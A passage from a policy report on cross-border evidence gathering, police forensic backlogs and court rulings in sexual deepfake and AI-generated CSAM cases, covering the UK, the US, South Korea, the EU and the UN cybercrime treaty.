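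### How mutual legal assistance works

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for a criminal case. Say the detective in Leeds wants to read the suspect's private messages. US law generally forbids American companies from giving the contents of messages to foreign police, so the detective asks a prosecutor to draft a letter of request. The letter must set out the facts, the offence and what the messages are likely to prove.

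The letter goes to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department, where lawyers check whether it meets American standards. A request for the contents of messages must show probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. English police don't normally work to that standard, so the lawyers may send the letter back with questions. Once they are satisfied, an American prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant and serves it on the company. The company hands the messages to US officials, who send them to England.

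This takes about ten months, according to CodaMail's *United Kingdom*, a country guide that covers data-sharing agreements. The figure matches the average that a US presidential review group gave in 2013, so it may be out of date. A detective who waits that long will usually miss the six-month limit that still applies to the basic English sharing offence.

Asking a US company directly is a quicker way for foreign police to get the records that matter most for tracing someone. US law lets companies hand over basic account details, including IP addresses, without an American court order, and many large platforms do so. A local force can use this route in an ordinary case, but the company decides whether to answer.

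### How often foreign companies answer South Korean police

South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses (58%), according to Jung's (2026) report from a forum in Seoul, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*.

The 58% figure probably overstates success, because a company can respond by refusing. But an unanswered request doesn't always end a case, since police may have other leads. The figures also don't separate deepfake cases from others.

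At the same forum, a Seoul police team leader urged South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that runs the treaty, invited South Korea in 2023, and the invitation is valid until February 2028. Police also want liaison offices, or "Korean desks", in the countries where the big platforms are based.

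Joining would help police get data preserved but wouldn't oblige a foreign company to answer them directly. Choung Wan, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times that police have no direct jurisdiction over overseas platforms and can only request cooperation (*Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps*, 2025).

### What changed at Telegram

Enforcement can depend heavily on a company's willingness to cooperate. Telegram, the messaging app where many South Korean deepfake groups operated, is an example. French police arrested its founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and he faces charges of complicity in the spread of CSAM. Less than a month after his arrest, he announced that Telegram would give authorities users' IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests, Fortune (2024) reported. Its policy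 had previously allowed this only in terrorism cases, according to 404 Media.

Telegram's own figures show that it began answering far more requests for user data in late 2024. It had met 14 requests from US authorities in the first nine months of that year but 900 by the end of it, 404 Media found. In the UK, more than 98% of the requests it answered that year came in the final quarter, according to Gizmodo. Worldwide, it gave authorities data on 22,777 users in the first quarter of 2025, up from 5,826 a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. Some of the increase may have come from police sending more requests once they knew Telegram was answering them.

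The timing strongly suggests that the arrest, and the policy change that followed it, caused most of the increase. But Telegram had been able to provide such data all along. In India, its largest market, it answered almost 7,000 requests in the first nine months of 2024, while answering hardly any from the US.

South Korean police set up a hotline with Telegram in September 2024, and the company began replying within 24 hours. *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the company had answered over 95% of requests since the previous October and supplied more than 1,000 sets of user data. Police used Telegram's data to arrest a key operator of a group chat that had targeted 234 victims, the first arrest in the country to come from the company's information.

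The hotline was handling about three requests a day in March 2025, according to The Korea Times, which works out to roughly 1,100 a year. If the 26,697 requests cover about a year, Telegram received only a small share of them, and most of the unanswered ones went to other companies.

Police and experts say offenders are moving to Signal, SimpleX and Viber, but they give no figures. Signal keeps almost no data about its users beyond when they registered and when they last connected, so even a fast reply to a request for data would rarely identify anyone. Moving to Signal does limit the audience an offender can reach, because its groups can have at most 1,000 people, while a Telegram channel can have unlimited subscribers.

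Few governments can copy France's arrest of Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, who is a French citizen and had landed at an airport near Paris. The owner of an obscure nudification site may be anonymous and never enter the country that wants to prosecute them.

### Faster routes to evidence

Governments have agreed several ways to avoid the long wait for mutual legal assistance, but the ones that work best don't cover every country or every offence.

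| Route | Who can use it | Offences | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US agreement under the CLOUD Act | British and American investigators, through a government office | Those with a maximum sentence of at least 3 years | In force since 2022 |
| Budapest Convention | Authorities in 82 countries | Listed cybercrimes, and electronic evidence of any crime | In force since 2004 |
| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Authorities in countries that ratify it | As above | 4 of the 5 ratifications it needs |
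| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and prosecutors in the EU, except Denmark | Any crime for basic account records; mostly those with a maximum of at least 3 years for messages | Applies since August 2026 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Authorities in countries that ratify it | Listed offences, and electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum of at least 4 years | 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs |

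The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lifts the ban on American companies disclosing messages to countries that sign an agreement with the United States. To qualify, a country must show respect for human rights and due process (Salgado, 2025, *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*). Only the UK and Australia had agreements by 2025, and talks with Canada and the EU have been lengthy, according to Lawfare. British police send their orders through a Home Office unit, and the American company can then respond without going through an American court.

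British authorities have used the agreement heavily, but hardly ever to get stored messages, the kind of evidence a deepfake case needs. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025), citing a Justice Department document, reports that they made 20,142 requests in the first two years. All but 37 were made under the UK's surveillance law, mostly to intercept communications as they happened. The other 37 were court orders for stored messages. The UK has kept sending requests for mutual legal assistance at the same rate as before the agreement.

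Part of the reason is that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* covers only serious crime, which it defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. England's offences of sharing an intimate image carry lower maximums, so they don't qualify. Fraud, blackmail and CSAM offences do, as does supplying a nudification tool, which has a maximum of exactly three years.

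British police also can't use the agreement to get data about an American citizen or anyone in the United States. If a man in Texas sends deepfakes to a woman in Leeds, the police still have to request his data through mutual legal assistance or pass the case to the FBI.

The Budapest Convention has many more members, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists another 13 countries that have been invited to join. The convention doesn't require members to punish sexual deepfakes of adults, but its powers to secure evidence apply to any crime. Each member has a contact point, open day and night, through which local police can ask another country to preserve data before a platform deletes it. To read any preserved messages, the police still have to send a formal request and wait.

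The convention's Second Protocol would let authorities ask a company in another member country directly for subscriber details, and ask a domain registrar who registered a website. That could help police find the people behind nudification sites. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* reports that 52 countries have signed the protocol, but only Japan, Serbia, Hungary and Costa Rica have ratified it. One more ratification will bring it into force, but it won't bind American companies until the United States ratifies it too.

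The strongest new tool is the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. A court or prosecutor in one member state can now send an order straight to a company's representative in another, and the company has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. The court or prosecutor can also order the company to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. The rules cover any provider that offers services in the EU, wherever it stores the data. A company that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

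With a prosecutor's approval, a local detective in the EU can use it in an ordinary deepfake case to find out who is behind an account. To get messages, the detective needs a judge's approval, and the offence must usually carry at least three years in prison. American companies may still object that US law forbids them to disclose messages, since the EU has no CLOUD Act agreement with the US.

The regulation has applied for less than four months, and many countries weren't ready for it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the European Commission began proceedings in March 2026 against 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the accompanying directive. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states on the day the regulation took effect. It is too early to tell how often companies meet the deadline.

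### The UN treaty and its critics

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could reach countries that will never join a European treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 96 countries have signed it. The United States has not, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has received only three in a little over a year.

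The treaty requires members to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of intimate images, but its definition refers to images that were private when recorded, which fits a real photograph much better than a deepfake. Countries can also opt out. Qatar, the first to ratify, declared that it isn't bound by the articles on intimate images, CSAM and grooming, because they conflict with Islamic law and its values, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

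Human rights groups object mainly to how far the evidence powers reach. A government could ask for electronic evidence of any crime for which its own law allows four years in prison, and some governments punish gay relationships or criticism of officials that severely. According to TechCentral.ie, Microsoft objected that the offence of unauthorised access could criminalise testing systems for security flaws.

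Supporters reply that the treaty contains protections. It forbids reading any of its articles as permission to suppress human rights, and a country may refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. A US official told a UN committee in 2024 that the new powers had to come with strong safeguards in each country's law. United Nations in Iraq also stresses the treaty's practical benefits, such as a global round-the-clock contact network and help for countries with little capacity to investigate.

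The right to refuse protects a dissident only if the country that holds the data chooses to refuse. The critics have the better argument when two governments both imprison people for the same kind of speech, because the treaty doesn't require either to refuse the other's requests.

The treaty may also get broader before it takes effect. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals for an additional protocol. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. The EU, Norway, the UK and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds new offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention can already apply to crimes committed with AI, because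 it doesn't depend on the technology used.

### Getting hold of the suspect

If police identify a suspect abroad, they can ask the country where he lives to extradite him. A court there checks whether the request meets the treaty's terms, and a minister often makes the final decision. With appeals, this can take years.

Minor offences usually don't qualify for extradition. Under the treaty between the UK and the United States, the conduct must be punishable by a year or more in prison in both countries. England's offence of creating a deepfake doesn't meet that threshold in either country, so an American couldn't be extradited to England for making a deepfake and keeping it private. Someone who published a deepfake to cause distress could be extradited, because both countries allow prison sentences of up to two years for doing so.

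Many countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, don't extradite their own citizens. Some will prosecute them at home instead if the victim's country sends the evidence.

Deportation can be quicker than extradition if the suspect isn't a citizen of the country he lives in, because that country only has to remove him. South Korea brought home a group of phishing suspects from Cambodia in October 2025. Financial News' *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October* (2025) quotes a police chief who linked their return to a fall in phishing. Police had also set up a new anti-fraud team the month before, so it isn't clear how much the suspects' return contributed. The article doesn't separate cases involving AI.

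None of this helps if police don't know who the offender is. In the Arup fraud, Hong Kong police knew which bank accounts received the money but have not announced a suspect.

### When the offender stays out of reach

US federal courts can't begin a trial without the defendant, so when prosecutors indict someone they can't arrest, the case may stall for years. The indictment does come with an arrest warrant, which can make travel risky for the rest of the suspect's life. French and Italian courts can convict someone in their absence, though the person can often get a new trial if police later find them. Such a conviction gives the victim an official finding of guilt, but the offender serves no sentence unless caught.

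Governments can also impose sanctions, which freeze any assets within their reach and forbid people to do business with the person named. In 2024, the United States, the UK and Australia sanctioned the alleged administrator of the ransomware group LockBit. Companies take a legal risk if they pay a ransom to a sanctioned person. Sanctions can therefore cut a hacker's income without an arrest, but they would have little effect on someone who posts deepfakes for free.

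A government can try to have sexual images removed or blocked. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Telegram promised South Korea's media regulator in September 2024 that it would remove deepfake pornography immediately. But Kim Byung-joon, who leads a team at the regulator, told the Seoul forum that overseas sites in general rarely comply with removal requests and that there is "no practical way to compel them".

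The regulator then asks South Korean internet providers to block access. The original stays online, people can copy it to other servers, and anyone with a VPN can still reach it. But a block may still help the victim, because the people whose opinion she fears most, such as her family, classmates and colleagues, mostly live in South Korea.

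## Do police, prosecutors and courts have enough staff and time?

Even when the suspect and the evidence are in the victim's own town, a case can wait months for someone to work on it. In England and Wales, the clearest shortage is of people to examine phones and computers. Many detectives who investigate online child abuse also have too many cases, and the Crown Court has a very long queue. Most figures on staffing and delay don't count AI-made material separately, but deepfake cases wait in the same queues as other cases.

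### The queue for phones and computers

Police in England and Wales had over 25,000 devices awaiting examination in 2022, according to *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022) by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate. The true number was probably higher, because the count missed some devices. Some forces started examining a device within weeks, while others took up to 18 months.

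The queue is about as long today. The Forensic Capability Network, a national body that supports police forensic units, puts it at roughly 26,000 devices in its *National Forensic Strategic Threat & Risk Assessment (ForSTRA) 2026*, using police data from 2025. It also reports that waiting times have risen by 32%. In February 2026, a House of Lords committee gave a lower figure of over 20,000 but agreed that the backlog had not shrunk in years, according to Computer Weekly.

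All these totals are rough, because forces start counting at different points. Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025) inquiry that a phone may reach the forensic unit weeks or months after an officer seizes it. She said some forces may count the phone as waiting from the day it is seized, and others only once the unit has accepted it.

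If the queue has hardly grown but waits are longer, police forces are probably examining fewer devices each month. The average wait is roughly the number of devices in the queue divided by the number examiners finish each month. With 26,000 devices in the queue, for example, the wait is ten months if examiners finish 2,600 a month and 13 months if they finish 2,000.

Two likely reasons for a slowdown are that devices hold more data than they used to and that forensic units are badly short of staff. The inspectorate put the typical smartphone's storage at 16 gigabytes in 2013 and 128 gigabytes by 2022. About 40% of police digital forensics posts are vacant, compared with an industry benchmark of 1.9%, and many skilled examiners leave for jobs outside policing.

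Waits vary widely between forces. Through freedom of information requests, Computer Weekly found that Greater Manchester had 1,349 devices waiting. The City of London Police, a much smaller force, had 76, none of which had waited more than a month. In Northern Ireland, 112 devices had waited over a year, eight of them over two years.

The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that forces always prioritise urgent requests (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)). A sexual deepfake of an adult will rarely count as urgent unless the offender is also stalking or threatening the victim. Meir said that computers waiting more than 12 months tend to come from lower-priority cases, so victims of deepfakes may well wait longer than average.

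### Detectives with 54 cases each

The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its most recent evidence on online child abuse in *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse* (April 2026), which draws on two rounds of force inspections, in 2021/22 and 2023–25. The National Crime Agency receives most reports from technology companies and passes them to local forces. Its referrals rose 66%, from 12,469 in 2023 to 20,704 in 2024.

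Some of the rise may reflect better reporting by platforms. The figures don't show how many referrals involved AI, and the inspectors' comments on AI come from outside their inspections. But the UK's policing leads on child sexual abuse list AI image tools and encrypted messaging among the developments giving offenders more opportunities (National Crime Agency, *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility* (2026)).

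Inspectors found that many forces didn't have enough staff for this work, even after earlier warnings. In one force, some officers had between 30 and 54 cases each. Another force had 81 referrals on which nobody had yet sought a warrant or made an arrest. Some were over a year old, and it didn't know the age of others.

Overloaded teams also take shortcuts. Some forces invited suspects to voluntary interviews instead of arresting them, often to manage workloads. One team would seize a suspect's devices, leave him at home without restrictions, and interview him only after examining them, up to 12 months later. Refuge's support workers complained about voluntary interviews in intimate image cases too. Heavy caseloads may partly explain the practice there, rather than only poor judgement by individual officers.

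Charges and prosecutions for child sexual abuse were at their "highest ever levels", according to a Home Office reply quoted in *Police are 'too busy to arrest paedophiles', new report says* (Partridge, 2026). But the backlog of referrals can grow even when charges are at a record high.

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse probably take up more police time than copies of known images. Police compare seized images with a national database, which automatically grades any image that officers have seen before. A new image has no match, so a specialist has to view it, grade it and try to identify the child. If the image is AI-generated, officers could spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. They can't safely skip the search, because the image may be an altered photo of a real child.

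### 21 million reports a year

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of grooming and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, including 1.5 million with some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

The link between AI and the exploitation can be loose. NCMEC's *The work never stops* explains that the count includes images staff judged to be AI-generated, as well as chats, files and other activity in which AI was connected to the exploitation "in some way".

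| Reports in 2025 | Number | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| All CyberTipline reports | 21.3 million | 100% |
| Any link to generative AI | 1.5 million | 7% |
| The same, without Amazon's reports on training data | about 400,000 | 2% |
| Offender had, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM | over 182,000 | 0.9% |

Most of the AI-related reports came from Amazon, which found suspected CSAM in data for training AI models. These 1.1 million reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim. They also exaggerate the growth in AI-related reports. NCMEC counted 67,000 in 2024. The total grew about 22-fold in the next year, but only about sixfold without Amazon's reports.

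NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company supplied enough information for police to act on, usually including user details, the imagery and a possible location. In 2025 it passed on 18.8 million referrals, and 4.5 million reports it classed as "informational" because they had too little information or concerned images already reported many times. The two figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports received, so they can't be used to calculate the exact share that were referrals. In more than 10% of company reports, NCMEC couldn't tell where the offence had happened.

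Most reports concern users outside the United States, but NCMEC traced 1.9 million to individual US states. The country has 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which bring together local, state and federal investigators. That averages about 31,000 reports a year for each task force, or 85 a day. One user can generate many reports, so there are fewer cases than reports, but no task force could investigate more than a small part of them.

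The number of usable reports is likely to grow. NCMEC says that Amazon, Grindr and xAI improved their reports in early 2026, which gives police more leads but no more staff to follow them. In 2025, the federal government moved many Homeland Security investigators, including some who worked on child exploitation, to immigration enforcement.

### What officers and lawyers say about training

England and Wales had no national course on investigating online child abuse when the inspectorate reported in April 2026. Officers often told inspectors that they didn't feel well equipped for the work. National guidance exists, but inspectors thought its length of 128 pages made it hard to use. Warwickshire Police paid an outside company to develop a five-day course. The inspectorate asked the College of Policing to introduce a national course by the end of December 2026.

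Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, an American lawyer who represents people in cases involving deepfaked nudes, told Michigan Public that he had never seen such a case two years earlier and now has five or six at any one time. He works with police to explain the technology. He says many people still expect something like a crude Photoshop job that anyone could spot.

Specialist courses would not reach the local officer who takes the first report of a sexual deepfake. If that officer doesn't secure the suspect's phone on the first day, they can lose the case before any specialist sees it. Police investigation is also weak in general. The Victims' Commissioner's *Investigation and safeguarding failures must not be compounded by growing pressures* reports that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, rated no force good or outstanding at investigating crime in its latest round of inspections.

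### How delay ends cases

Suppose a man in England shares a sexual image of his former partner on 1 March. She reports him within days, and police seize his phone in April. The forensic unit examines the phone a year later and finds that he used a second account to send the image to her employer.

By then, the internet provider may have deleted the records that would link him to the second account. The six-month limit for starting a case on the basic sharing offence also ran out on 1 September. Unless police had enough other evidence to start proceedings before that date, prosecutors could charge him only with the sharing offences that require proof of motive.

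If the image was a deepfake that he made himself, prosecutors could also charge him with the creation offence, which has a three-year time limit. A one-year wait for the forensic unit would not rule out that charge, but a two-year wait could if the woman discovered the image more than a year after he made it.

Victims may also give up during long investigations. Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, told the Lords inquiry that cases degrade and complainants suffer while police wait for evidence from devices. In 2022, inspectors found that police had kept some victims' phones for many months. Nearly a third of the intimate image cases in Refuge's data ended because the victim withdrew or couldn't support the case, but the data don't show how many would have continued if police had been quicker.

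Cases that reach court may face another long wait. The Crown Court had nearly 80,000 open cases at the end of September 2025, about twice as many as before the pandemic. Magistrates' courts try the basic sharing offence and the creation offence, so those cases normally avoid the Crown Court queue. The queue matters more for serious fraud, CSAM and stalking cases, and for defendants who plead not guilty and so need a trial.

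Shortages can also harm defendants. A defendant who says his flatmate made a deepfake may need his own expert to examine the laptop. Doughty Street Chambers' *Growing risk of miscarriages of justice* warns that extra costs and workload are making defence experts harder to hire. If courts processed more cases without fixing this, they would probably convict more innocent people as well as more guilty ones.

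### Is it a matter of money or of practice?

Some of the delay comes from the way police work, and more money alone wouldn't remove it. Meir told the Lords inquiry that officers often take every device at a scene and ask the forensic unit to examine them all at once. She wants officers to decide first what evidence they need and which device is likely to hold it. In 2022, investigators complained that prosecutors asked for unnecessary examinations. Inspectors found that some forces had missed out on funding because they didn't know about it.

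A study of how 35 police forces organised digital forensics between 2012 and 2022 found that a scoring system meant to prioritise the most important cases had given examiners and officers extra tasks, which affected the speed of their work. Forces also rarely shared what they had learned with each other, according to the University of Exeter's *"Ineffective" organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*.

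Cheshire and Warwickshire are the best evidence that a police force can keep up with online child abuse referrals. Neither had a backlog when inspectors visited. Cheshire tracks every case from first research to trial, so managers can see where work is piling up. Warwickshire reviews each new referral within a day. But Cheshire's team is well staffed, and its officers handle no more than ten investigations each, so its success doesn't show that better organisation alone would be enough elsewhere. Cheshire also had the highest charge rate for intimate image abuse in Refuge's data, though that may have little to do with its child abuse team.

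Good procedures don't guarantee good investigations either. The April report praised Durham for requiring its forensic unit to finish device examinations in online child abuse cases within nine months. That is still longer than the six-month limit for the basic sharing offence. In January 2026 a separate inspection of Durham made findings on online child sexual exploitation that Police Professional's *Online CSE* (2026) called "deeply troubling".

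Better practice can't fill empty posts either. If 40% of a forensic unit's 100 posts are vacant, it has 60 people, and filling the vacancies would increase its staff by two-thirds. People leave partly because of pay and poor career prospects. Some units have also stopped sending devices to private laboratories because, for the first time, they can't afford it.

Police priorities matter most for fraud. In its 2023 fraud strategy, the UK government acknowledged that fraud made up over 40% of crime but received less than 1% of police resources. Most forces have so few fraud investigators that they could not take on many more cases even if the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau sent them. Many fraudsters are abroad, so convictions would not keep pace if police staffed fraud in proportion to its volume. But it is hard to explain a share below 1% except as a choice to put other crimes first.

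Child protection can suffer in the same way. Leaders of Lincolnshire Police had known since 2021 that their specialist safeguarding teams were short of resources, but in a report published in July 2026, inspectors still rated the force inadequate at investigating child abuse (Police Professional's *Force knew of child protection staffing gaps 'since 2021'* (2026)).

New officers are mostly meant for work other than digital investigation. The UK government's policing white paper (2026) repeats a target of 13,000 more neighbourhood officers by the end of the Parliament. The Victims' Commissioner reports that police chiefs also expect to spend police time worth £480 million on offenders who break their licence conditions or reoffend after release. Chief constables who want more digital investigators will therefore have to take many of them from work that the public can see.

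### Specialist staff and shared laboratories

Sorting devices during the search is one of the more promising ways to shorten the queue. Northumbria Police has trained specialists to check devices at the suspect's home, so officers can leave behind those that hold nothing relevant. Inspectors say this has made investigations better and quicker, but they give no before-and-after figures. The approach also depends on officers searching the home, which they often don't do in cases involving adult victims.

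Sharing laboratories could help small forces. Five forces in the East Midlands already share a forensics hub, and the government has proposed a National Forensic Service to set common standards and reduce backlogs.

A national service would save little by ending the most obvious duplication between forces. Each force has to test its own forensic tools to show that they work reliably, which takes digital units across the country about 4,500 working days a year, the work of about 20 full-time staff, and costs £1.4 million. By comparison, Paul Gibson, the police lead on forensics, roughly estimated for the Lords inquiry that forces spend £500–550 million a year on in-house forensic work of all kinds. The service would probably gain more by sending devices from forces with long queues to examiners who could start sooner.

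### AI tools that sort seized material

About a third of police forces in England and Wales use automation to sort the contents of seized devices, according to Meir. These tools can match files against known abuse images, group pictures by what they show, and find messages on a particular subject. Officers can then start with the material most likely to matter instead of scrolling through every photo.

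Many of the claims made for AI tools that review devices come from the companies that sell them. Barnhart, in *How police can enforce the Take It Down Act*, writes that agencies spend an average of 69 hours per case reviewing devices, and that AI can automate much of this work. She works for Cellebrite, which makes software for extracting and analysing phone data. The 69-hour average may be right, but it doesn't measure how much time the software saves.

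National figures show little sign of large time savings so far. Waiting times rose by 32% despite years of investment in automation and other digital tools, and the Forensic Capability Network says this spending has not yet delivered all the expected benefits. The waits might have been longer without it. A fair test would compare similar forces with and without the tools, and count the evidence each missed as well as the hours each saved. The government plans a £115 million National Centre for AI in Policing, which is supposed to test such products, according to techUK's *Policing enters a new era*.

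Even very good software would speed up only part of the work. Examiners still have to unlock the phone and copy its contents, and an officer has to check what the software finds. Police must also look for evidence that helps the suspect. Software that finds 200 deepfakes on a shared laptop may miss the one message showing that somebody else was using it that evening.

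## What do courts do with the cases that reach them?

In most of the sexual deepfake cases described so far, the defendant pleaded guilty, so the court only had to decide the sentence. Defendants who fight the charge often admit what they did but argue that the offence doesn't cover it, so small differences in the wording of a law can decide the case.

### Lack of consent and intent to cause distress

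Suppose a man in England posts a real nude photograph of his former girlfriend in a group chat. He tells police he wanted to impress his friends and never expected her to find out.

Under the 2015 Act, a prosecutor had to prove both that the complainant did not consent and that the defendant meant to cause her distress. A court could not find this intent merely because distress was a natural and probable result. If the magistrates thought the defendant's story might be true, they had to acquit him.

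Under the basic offence that replaced it in 2024, the prosecutor only has to prove that he intentionally shared the picture, that she did not consent and that he did not reasonably believe she did. Claiming that he wanted to impress his friends is no longer a defence, and by doing so he admits most of the offence. He could still argue that she agreed to the sharing, but sending him the picture herself doesn't show that she did.

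The defendant's motive now mainly affects how severely a court can punish him. The maximum sentence is six months for the basic offence and two years if he wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. If a court isn't sure about the motive, it can acquit him of the serious offence and convict him of the basic one.

The old law protected a man who knew the woman would object, as long as he hoped she would never find out. Some people would argue that the change makes criminals of the merely thoughtless, such as a teenager who forwards a picture without thinking about the person in it. The low maximum penalty and the rule that prosecutors must consider the public interest partly address this concern.

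Other countries use different tests. For an image of an adult, the US Take It Down Act requires proof that the publisher intended harm or caused it, so the man in the group chat could be convicted if she lost a job because of the picture. Australia's federal offence requires proof that the sender knew the person did not consent, or was reckless about it, but not proof of malice.

South Korea removed its requirement to prove an intent to distribute in 2024, but other gaps remain. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study of deepfake sex crimes for Gyeonggi Province, points out that the law assumes the offender edited an existing image. It may not cover a picture that an AI model generates from scratch, even if it depicts a recognisable person. Nor does it cover a post that puts a woman's ordinary, unedited photo and personal details beside a sex video of somebody else, although viewers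 will assume she is the woman in the video and the harm to her can be as bad as from a deepfake.

### United States v. Anderegg

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated CSAM at home. The decision, the most important American ruling so far on such images, depended on the difference between possessing an image and making or sending it.

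The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a child's account. The user had also told the child how he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. They conceded that the images did not depict a real child.

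Anderegg argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the possession charge. Three Supreme Court decisions mattered most:

- In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found obscene films in a man's house. The Court held that the government can punish people for selling obscene material but not merely for having it at home.
- In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban the possession of CSAM showing real children, even at home. Ohio was trying to protect the children and destroy the market for their abuse, not to control what the viewer thought.
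- In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show a minor. Making them abuses no child, so the reason for the *Osborne* exception was missing.

The law the Court struck down in 2002 also covered material that was not obscene. Material is obscene, roughly, if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law that covers only obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors exist. Prosecutors used this law against Anderegg.

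| Material | Can the government punish possession at home? | Can it punish distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene images of adults | No (*Stanley*) | Yes |
| Sexual images of a real child, obscene or not | Yes (*Osborne*) | Yes |
| Sexual images of no real child, not obscene | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
| Sexual images of no real child, obscene | No, in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) | Yes |

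The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, so the case involved commerce as well as a private home. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only images of adults, because the *Stanley* decision depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed. The full opinion appears in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

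The government then argued that it had strong enough reasons to override the right. It said that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images could make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM. It also said that because AI images now look real, prosecutors would struggle to prove that any given picture shows an actual child. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002, and an appeals court can't overrule it.

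The 2002 decision left room for the government to show a much stronger link between such images and child abuse. In *Anderegg* the government mostly repeated its old arguments, and the judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. Better evidence could therefore lead to a different result in another case.

Judge Lee wrote the court's opinion and a separate one, joined by Judge Kolar, that asked the Supreme Court for guidance. He noted that Justice Thomas had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture shows a real child. Lee also raised a point the government had not. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. If AI images create demand for real ones as training material, the argument that virtual images harm no child becomes much weaker.

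Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and the ruling is narrow. It doesn't protect someone who turns an ordinary photo of a real girl into a fake nude. The 2002 decision did not cover such pictures because they affect the interests of real children. The ruling also gives no right to buy, send or import obscene images. Someone who generates images at home has usually both produced and possessed them, so a production charge may cover nearly the same conduct. The appeals court did not decide whether that charge would survive a similar challenge.

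The decision matters most when police find images on a computer but can't prove who made them or how they got there. Possession alone would be enough in England, because the law there treats a realistic fake as a pseudo-photograph.

PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a statement by a child protection group, urges the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Court to clarify the law. The government's ordinary 90-day period for asking the Court to hear the case ended on 23 November 2026, though the Court can allow more time. No request appears to have been reported.

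### Laws against election deepfakes

American laws against political deepfakes face a harder constitutional test because the First Amendment gives its strongest protection to political speech, including satire and many false statements. A law that singles out speech for its content usually has to be the narrowest way of achieving a very important aim.

California passed two such laws in September 2024. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content within 120 days of an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It let recipients sue for damages. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election.

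Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr. Reagan", sued on the day the governor signed the laws. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X joined the challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Judge John Mendez struck down the platform law in August 2025. Later that month, he also ruled against AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025).

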